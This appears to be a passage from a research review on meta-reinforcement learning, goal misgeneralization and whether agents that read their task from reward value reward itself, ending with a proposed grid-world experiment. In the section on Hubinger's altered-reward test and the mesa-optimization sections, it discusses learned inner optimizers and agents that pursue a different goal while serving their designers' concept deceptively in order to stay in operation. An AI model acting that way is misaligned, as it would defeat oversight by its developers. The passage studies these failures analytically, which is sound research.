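Grigsby and colleagues then added a new reward for reaching a hidden target in all 50 environments. They chose targets from places that MetaBFM had already visited while exploring, so the task required only familiar movements. Inference mode gradually learned to reach the targets, while reward-following mode stayed close to chance.

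The two modes share one set of weights, so the network could evidently make the necessary movements. Reward-following mode failed because it didn't work out from the reward where to go. The poor results on the five held-out tasks look more like a lack of skill, since inference mode could respond to a new reward in the same surroundings when the movements were familiar. This explanation is tentative, because the reward for reaching a target may also have been easier to fit.

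### Success on held-out tasks

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report a much better result on Meta-World. Their agent succeeded more than half the time on held-out kinds of task in ML45 and the smaller ML10, and beat the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points.

METTA's memory is itself a small model that keeps learning as the agent acts. At each step it takes the latest observation, action and reward, forms two different encodings of them, $k_t$ and $v_t$, and adjusts its parameters $\mathcal{M}$ so that it can better predict one from the other:

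$$\mathcal{M}_t=\mathcal{M}_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_{\mathcal{M}}(k_t)-v_t\right\|^2$$

Here $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the memory's prediction and $\eta_t$ is the size of the adjustment. The memory starts fresh in each trial, and the agent also keeps a summary of every earlier trial. The rest of the network, including the way it forms the encodings, stays fixed after training.

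The result doesn't contradict MetaBFM's failure, because the set-ups differ. In ML10 and ML45, METTA's agent receives the coordinates of its goal, so it has to recognise which kind of manipulation the task requires but not where the object should end up. Grigsby and colleagues used a different version of the simulator, started training from recorded demonstrations, and used one network for several objectives. The results would conflict only if both agents had trained on the same data and received the same observations.

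When Najar and colleagues switched off the memory's adjustments during testing, performance hardly changed on ML10, where the agent received the goal's coordinates. This casts doubt on their claim that the adaptive memory explains the transfer to new kinds of task. The adjustments did help when the agent had to find the goal. They mattered a great deal in a maze with reward only at the goal. They also mattered in a pushing task with a hidden target, where the agent without them did much worse in the first trial and was still behind after 25.

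The network's internal representations of new tasks appeared close to those of related training tasks. The transfer may have occurred partly because the agent treated each new task as a variation on a familiar one, which would be a sensible strategy when the goal's coordinates are available. The result is evidence that manipulation skills carry over, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would give up a goal that had stopped earning reward.

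### When the situation changes partway through

METTA's task stays the same throughout an episode, as in most of these tests. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Kuo and colleagues, the bandit agents that coped well with arms whose payoffs changed had trained on such arms. For an agent trained only on fixed tasks, a change partway through an episode is new, even if the agent has practised both tasks separately.

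Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B. After 100 pulls in task A, an agent that believes its task is fixed will typically have seen 80 wins and 20 losses, a surplus of 60 wins. If the task then changes to B, losses exceed wins by an average of 0.6 per pull, so the agent needs about 100 more pulls before it again considers the two tasks equally likely. A simple average of the lever's payoffs takes just as long to fall to 0.5. In both cases, the delay grows with the time spent in task A before the change.

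An agent that expects occasional changes recovers sooner. Suppose it assumes a 2 per cent chance of a change after every pull. Then its belief in task A can never exceed 0.98 at the start of a pull, and three losses in a row are enough to bring it below 0.5, however long the lever paid before. But the agent sometimes discards good evidence, because any three pulls in task A have a 1 in 125 chance of all being losses.

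Some designs make changes in the task hard to detect because they ignore the order of events. Bhatia and colleagues point out that RL³'s value estimates don't depend on the order of the agent's experiences. METTA's standard method of combining earlier trials likewise treats their summaries as an unordered set. Ignoring order loses nothing in a fixed task and simplifies what the network has to learn, but after a change it mixes outdated evidence with current evidence. RL³ could still detect a change from the raw history it receives, and Najar and colleagues suggest adding information about recency for environments that change.

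Bhoopchand and colleagues ran an experiment in which the partner's behavior changed during a fixed task. For 900 steps the partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent followed and earned points. The partner then switched to an incorrect order, and the agent kept following, although it had already earned reward on the correct route and would have continued on that route from memory if the partner had disappeared. The partner's recent behavior overrode the agent's earlier rewards, which were better evidence of the correct order.

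The opposite problem appeared when the partner showed an incorrect route and then disappeared. The agent kept repeating the incorrect route alone, losing points. A single rule would produce both results: follow the partner if it is there, and otherwise repeat what the partner last did. Bhoopchand and colleagues illustrate each result with one episode, so their plots don't show how often either happens.

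Agents can also lose evidence that is still useful. After the partner left, this agent stayed on the correct route for several stretches of 900 steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps. A version trained with a partner that never disappeared couldn't stay on the route through even the first stretch. In worlds with very rough ground and many obstacles, the main agent followed its partner well but couldn't remember the route afterwards. It may have had the same aim in those worlds but lacked the memory it needed.

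### Evidence that the agent never collects

An agent can revise what it pursues only if it encounters evidence that it should. Najar and colleagues measured this in the maze with reward only at the goal. They recorded how much of the maze each agent visited and how much the places it visited overlapped from one trial to the next, where 1 means complete overlap.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between trials | Steps until success or time limit |
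|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

ECET and TrMRL are earlier meta-RL agents built on transformers. TrMRL returned to exactly the same parts of the maze in every trial, so it would never have found a goal that lay elsewhere, however many more trials it had. It may simply have had no method of searching systematically, though an observer might easily conclude that it was attached to the places it kept visiting.

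MetaBFM had a similar problem on the robot tasks. In reward-following mode it mostly repeated its first attempt, while in a separate exploration mode it kept reaching new parts of the table. Here too, the same network could explore, but only when the designers changed its settings.

An agent must be able to interpret what it finds as well as explore. Alchemy, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2021, was designed to test this. The agent uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, and a hidden set of rules determines what each potion does. The rules change between episodes but stay the same for the ten trials within one, so an agent that works them out early can use them in later trials. Two strong agents scored about as well as a simple strategy that uses potions at random, and far below an ideal Bayesian player. Replacing the three-dimensional graphics with symbols didn't improve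 their scores, so difficulty with perception or movement can't explain the result.

Alchemy's test episodes come from the same distribution as its training episodes, yet agents tested on it missed the hidden structure that every training episode contained. When an agent fails to infer an unfamiliar task, researchers should therefore check that it can infer familiar ones before attributing the failure to the task being unfamiliar.

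### Sorting the failures by cause

The first step is to determine whether the agent has lost competence or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with the sphere-following agent. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it navigated around obstacles as well as before and used that ability to collect penalties.

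Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do the task well. It is less clear whether the anti-expert case meets this requirement. The agent couldn't find the correct order alone, so leaving its partner would have stopped the losses without earning it many points. The similar agent learned to experiment on the easy version, which suggests that further training could supply the missing skill, but it is uncertain how much the harder worlds would require.

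A test of a language model separates ability from learned behaviour more cleanly. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. In each example, the computer first asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns. When a new expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. When it had none, Gopher often asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer, even though the prompt described a computer that gives the answer once all the values are known. The model could do the arithmetic, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question first.

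Once it is clear that the agent is competent, the remaining causes need different tests. The table gives an example of each, and a change that should correct the behaviour if the suggested cause is right.

| Cause | Example | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Task outside the prior | Walker trained only to walk, then rewarded for crouching | Train with rewards for other movements |
| Trusted cue | Agent that follows the anti-expert | Remove the partner before it shows a route |
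| Stale memory | Agent that repeats a wrong route after its partner leaves | Clear the agent's memory |
| Too little exploration | Maze agent that revisits the same places | Show the agent where the goal is |
| Missing skill | Possibly MetaBFM on the five held-out tasks | Train the required movements |

These causes often occur together. The agent trusted the anti-expert because its training contained no bad partners, so that failure belongs in both the first and second rows. Correcting one cause may expose another. Clearing the memory of the agent that was repeating a wrong route would probably stop it from losing so many points, but it still couldn't find the correct route because it had never learned to search for one.

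## What the agent values when it reads its task from reward

Sorting an agent's failures by cause doesn't show what it values when it succeeds. Suppose an agent on the lit grid picks up two shields, gets no points and turns to the apples. It may want points and have learned that shields don't earn any in this task. It may have stopped wanting shields and started wanting apples. Or it may be following a rule such as "after two failures, try the other object", in which case describing what it wants adds nothing to the explanation. All three explanations can fit all of its behavior in training.

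### Three readings of one agent

On the one-goal reading, the agent always values a high return, and only its beliefs about how to get one change. The best evidence is a test in which Wang and colleagues showed their agent photographs it had never seen. It can't have already stored a value for each image, but a single goal of getting points, plus a memory of which image had given one, is enough to handle every new pair. The reading also explains why an agent would start with the arm with the lowest reward when that arm reveals which one is best.

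On the many-values reading, the agent has separate terminal values, and the evidence determines which one is active. A person can want quiet in a library and noise at a concert without having a further goal that both serve. Training doesn't require the agent to have a shared goal of this kind either. The new photographs are harder for this reading to explain, because the agent would have to form a value on the spot for whichever image was rewarded. This reading then differs from the one-goal reading only in whether the agent would stop pursuing the image once it had reason to expect no points from it.

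The learned-response reading explains the agent's behaviour without attributing values to it. In a 2020 forum debate about RL², Nevan Wichers suggested a rule that would be enough for the photograph task: nine times out of ten, choose the image that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. This rule works for any pair of images and contains no goal. The learned-response reading also makes some failures less puzzling, since an agent that keeps following a misleading partner into penalties need not want anything the partner provides. Describing the agent as having goals is still useful if it predicts behaviour in situations that a list of trained responses doesn't cover.

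### Changing the reward that the agent sees

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) proposed training an agent that observes the reward from its previous step, then altering that observation at test time. The experiment would measure how far the agent keeps pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one. Hubinger suggested comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance the reward each available action would give. He also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or replacing it with an arbitrary function of the true reward.

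The purpose was to find out whether an agent stores its goal or looks it up. One commenter found this distinction unclear, because any goal is represented inside the agent and also refers to something outside it. Hubinger answered with three cases. In the first, which he called internalization, training writes the goal into the network's parameters. In the other two, the agent builds a model of the world that includes a concept such as "what humans want". In the second case, training makes the agent's goal point to whatever that concept turns out to contain. In the third, the agent wants something else and serves the concept only to stay in operation.

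When the observed reward changes, an agent with a stored goal should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both. An agent that looks up its goal should pursue the new reward and neglect the old one. The test can't distinguish an agent that looks up its goal sincerely from one that does so deceptively, though a small agent on a grid has no concept of its designers and so can't be trying to deceive them. One critic expected to learn little from the experiment because results in small environments might not carry over to large ones.

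In a comment on the same post, Wei Dai pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either a policy that a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained or an agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives as an input. He proposed calling the first an RL-trained agent and the second a reward-maximizer. Hubinger replied that he always meant the first, and that the other usage seems to assume that training by reward produces an agent that tries to get reward. As an example of how the new terms could be used, Dai conjectured that an agent without direct access to its rewards in training is less likely to become a reward-maximizer. If he is right, RL² agents, which receive their reward at every step, are more likely to become reward-maximizers than the 2021 XLand agent, which never saw its reward.

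For an RL² agent, though, Hubinger's test can fail to distinguish the three readings. Suppose the tasks on the lit grid differ only in whether shields or apples earn points. The experimenters run a shield task but alter the observed rewards so that apples appear to earn the points. The agent then receives exactly the inputs it would receive in an ordinary apple task. If it was trained well, it will collect apples, as all three readings predict. This result would show that the agent reads its task from reward, which was not in doubt, but not that it seeks reward. Removing the reward input doesn't settle the question either, because any agent that loses its only evidence about the task will fall to chance performance, as the bandit agents did.

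The change becomes informative when a second cue conflicts with it, or when the agent has reason to expect no reward from the object it has been pursuing.

### Could an inner learner have a goal of its own?

A fourth possibility is that the agent has one goal across all its tasks, but that goal isn't return. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer, which they defined as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This objective can differ from the one training uses to select the model, as long as the two agree closely enough during training.

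Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that RL² is a case of this, because an outer reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights of a network that comes to run an inner one in its activity. Conjecture, an AI safety company, lists four conditions for it to happen:

1. The agent observes things that correlate with reward.
2. It observes things that correlate with its past actions.
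3. It has a memory that lasts from one step to the next.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

According to the post, most reinforcement learning meets these conditions. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position, or if its policy is random enough that it reaches the same place by different routes. An agent without internal memory may be able to use marks in its environment in place of memory.

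The post itself calls this argument somewhat pedantic, and it is also too broad. An agent that can see where it has started has nothing to infer. If every policy that responds to its starting position counts as running an inner learning algorithm, we learn little about what an agent might be pursuing from knowing that it runs one.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, had made a similar objection in the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the forum post that started the 2020 debate. He called the adaptation of RL² agents "extremely basic RL theory". A policy depends on its observations, so an agent that faces unknown bandits will try the arms and then settle on the best, much as a Pong agent responds to the ball. This doesn't show that the network searches over plans, and Wichers's rule for the photographs involves no search at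 all.

The other side answered that the difference is one of degree. A forecaster who expects rain to follow rain has only learned a fact about the weather. If the patterns keep changing and the forecaster has to learn each new one from recent days, the same skill begins to resemble a general method of learning. The more general the method, the less the training tasks determine what the agent does with it, and the more room the agent has to pursue the wrong thing competently. That seems right, but the disagreement is then about how general a particular network's method is, which bandit results don't establish.

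Another question is why training would produce a learner inside the network when there is already one outside it. Hubinger answered that the outer algorithm can change the weights only after the agent has acted, so the agent has to use its activations to learn anything it needs during an episode. Another participant replied that the agent would probably still learn to adapt by itself even if an algorithm updated the weights after every step. In his view, the advantage of memory is that it can go straight from one set of counts to another, whereas small adjustments to the weights are a clumsy way of recording what has just happened. Others noted that a routine specialised for bandits can be much faster than a general training algorithm.

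Under any of these explanations, the inner learner keeps records quickly and needs no goal of its own. Another suggestion does give it a goal, because an inner learner with its own reward function could get faster feedback when rare rewards make the outer algorithm learn slowly.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method that deliberately produces something like this, using two reward functions. The method draws a task and a policy with random weights, then trains the policy on an intrinsic reward. After every few updates, it adjusts the intrinsic reward according to how those updates affected the return over the policy's whole lifetime, measured by the real reward. The policy itself never trains on the real reward. The best intrinsic reward may differ from the real one. In a maze with a single goal, for instance, it might reward entering new squares. If that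 learner were moved to a maze where new squares are dangerous, it would use the skills it had learned to explore them anyway.

This shows that an inner learner can score well with an objective that differs from the outer one. But the designers built in this inner learner, and it changes weights rather than activity. The result is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary RL² network, which receives the real reward as an input, would learn a substitute for that reward.

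### Whether the inner learner plans

Conjecture regards RL² itself as harmless and worries about learned planning, for which it gives three indications. Some earlier agents behaved as if they planned. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, may implement something like RL². The argument it finds most convincing uses a formula that it takes from Ortega and colleagues:

$$P(a\mid h)=\int P(a\mid \psi,h)\,P(\psi\mid h)\,d\psi$$

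Here $h$ is the history so far, $\psi$ is a possible task, and $P(a\mid\psi,h)$ is the probability that $a$ is the best action if the task is $\psi$. A network might approximate the integral through a form of planning, in which it samples a few likely tasks, works out the best action in each by predicting consequences, and picks the action that does best across them. Conjecture acknowledges that the network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once.

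However, this formula fits a network that imitates experts who know the task, not one that maximises return. In the eleven-arm bandit, an expert who knows the target never pulls the informative arm. The formula therefore gives that arm a probability of zero, yet the agent that Wang and colleagues trained pulled it first. For an agent trained on reward, the right formula is the Bayes-adaptive equation. This equation resembles planning even more closely because it accounts for what the agent will learn, so Conjecture's conclusion may still hold. But a network of stored responses can also satisfy the equation.

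A commenter on the post doubted the danger for a different reason. He expected that people would have to write planning into powerful systems, and that any planning that arose on its own would be too weak to matter. The post's author guessed instead that a learned planner could turn out much better than a hand-written one, though both described their views as hunches.

### Language models given the wrong rewards

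The experiment closest to the altered-reward test uses language models. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical reward after each response and included all earlier responses and rewards in the next prompt. The responses improved as this record grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that the models were optimising the reward.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewards shown in the prompt cause a language model's performance to improve. The tasks were two sets of programming problems, scored by the share of tests a program passed, and a text game about elementary science. Prompts showed true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts worst. A nine-billion-parameter model improved under every condition. It did about as well with random rewards or no rewards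 as with true ones, and only slightly worse on the programming problems with flipped rewards.

Six models then received a fixed set of five earlier attempts per problem, which made 360 pairs of model and problem. In 213 pairs, the attempts brought no improvement. In 133, they helped, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat both in only 14 pairs. The last figure probably understates the effect of reward, because ties count against true rewards, and ties must be common when a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

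Kwon and colleagues also measured how often the nine-billion-parameter model reproduced the best or the worst of ten earlier attempts.

| Contents of the prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

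Every change was in the direction expected of an agent that follows reward, but a failed attempt shown with its low score was still repeated more than three times as often as when the prompt contained no attempts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its repeat rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent, far more than any change of reward did. The effect of reward can fairly be called small overall, but its size depends on the comparison. Kwon and colleagues put it at about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt. That figure compares a flipped reward with no reward for the worst attempt, measured in log-probability. Comparing flipped with true rewards gives 27 per cent. For the best attempt, adding the true reward raised the repeat rate by 1.2 points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempt.

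These models behaved more like imitators with a slight sensitivity to reward than like reward-maximizers, which fits the learned-response reading. The result is less informative about agents that read their task from reward. Each programming prompt stated the problem, so the model knew its goal, as AdA did, and had good reason to distrust a label that marked a correct program as a failure. The models also had no training specifically in adapting to rewards in their prompts. Kwon and colleagues make no claims about models with such training, or about cases where the reward conflicts with what the model already prefers. The ORBIT models, which were trained across repeated trials, would be obvious candidates for the same test.

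### An experiment that could separate the readings

Someone may have run the altered-reward test on a small RL² agent, but no such result is well known. The experiment would require few resources, since it needs only the lit grid, a recurrent agent that receives its last action and reward, and four features in training.

1. In half of the tasks a shield earns a point with probability 0.8 and an apple with probability 0.2. In the other half the probabilities are reversed.
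2. A coloured border indicates which kind of task it is, and is right in 90 per cent of episodes. Separate groups of agents train with borders that are right 99 and 99.99 per cent of the time.
3. The reward input switches off for random stretches, with a flag to mark the gap, so that the agent doesn't mistake missing rewards for failures. The points still count towards training.
4. Some squares are grey, and nothing picked up from a grey square earns a point. Only apples ever lie on them.

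The researchers then freeze the weights and run three tests. In the first, the border indicates shields while the observed rewards favour apples. As with the lever, each contrary result (an unrewarded shield or a rewarded apple) divides the odds by four. Shields and apples are equally informative here, so the agent has no reason to explore. If the border is 90 per cent reliable, a Bayesian agent should therefore switch once the results against the border outnumber those for it by two. The required margin is four at 99 per cent reliability and seven at 99.99 per cent.

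The second test establishes a shield task with several rewarded shields, then switches the reward input off for longer than in any training episode. The third test begins the same way and also switches the input off, but the nearest shields lie on grey squares and others lie further away on ordinary ones. The agent has never met a shield on a grey square, and with its reward input off it can't learn from trying one.

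| Test | One goal | Many values | Learned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards contradict the border | Switches after about two, four or seven contrary results | Same | Close to two with the weakest border, but follows the strongest for much longer |
| Reward input off for a long time | Keeps collecting shields | Same | Drifts towards the border or towards chance |
| Nearest shields on grey | Walks past them to the others | Takes the nearest | No general prediction, and copies of the agent may differ |

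The researchers should record which object the agent approaches next, how many contrary results it sees before it switches, and how much both measures vary among at least 20 agents with different starting weights. Agents trained without the reward input, as in Hubinger's proposal, would provide a baseline, since they can only follow the border.

Only the test with grey squares can distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with many values, and its result depends on what the agent has learned about those squares. If the agent has learned only that grey spoils apples, it will take the nearest shield even if it wants points, just as an agent with many values would. It would have much better grounds for the general rule that grey spoils any object if training used ten kinds of object and placed nine of them on grey squares.

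An agent that walked past the grey shields might still have a terminal value for shields on ordinary squares, and no single test can rule that out. But researchers could repeat the experiment with other ways of cancelling a reward, each withheld from one kind of object during training. If the agent passed every test, they would have to add a new exception to the many-values reading for each result, but none to the one-goal reading.
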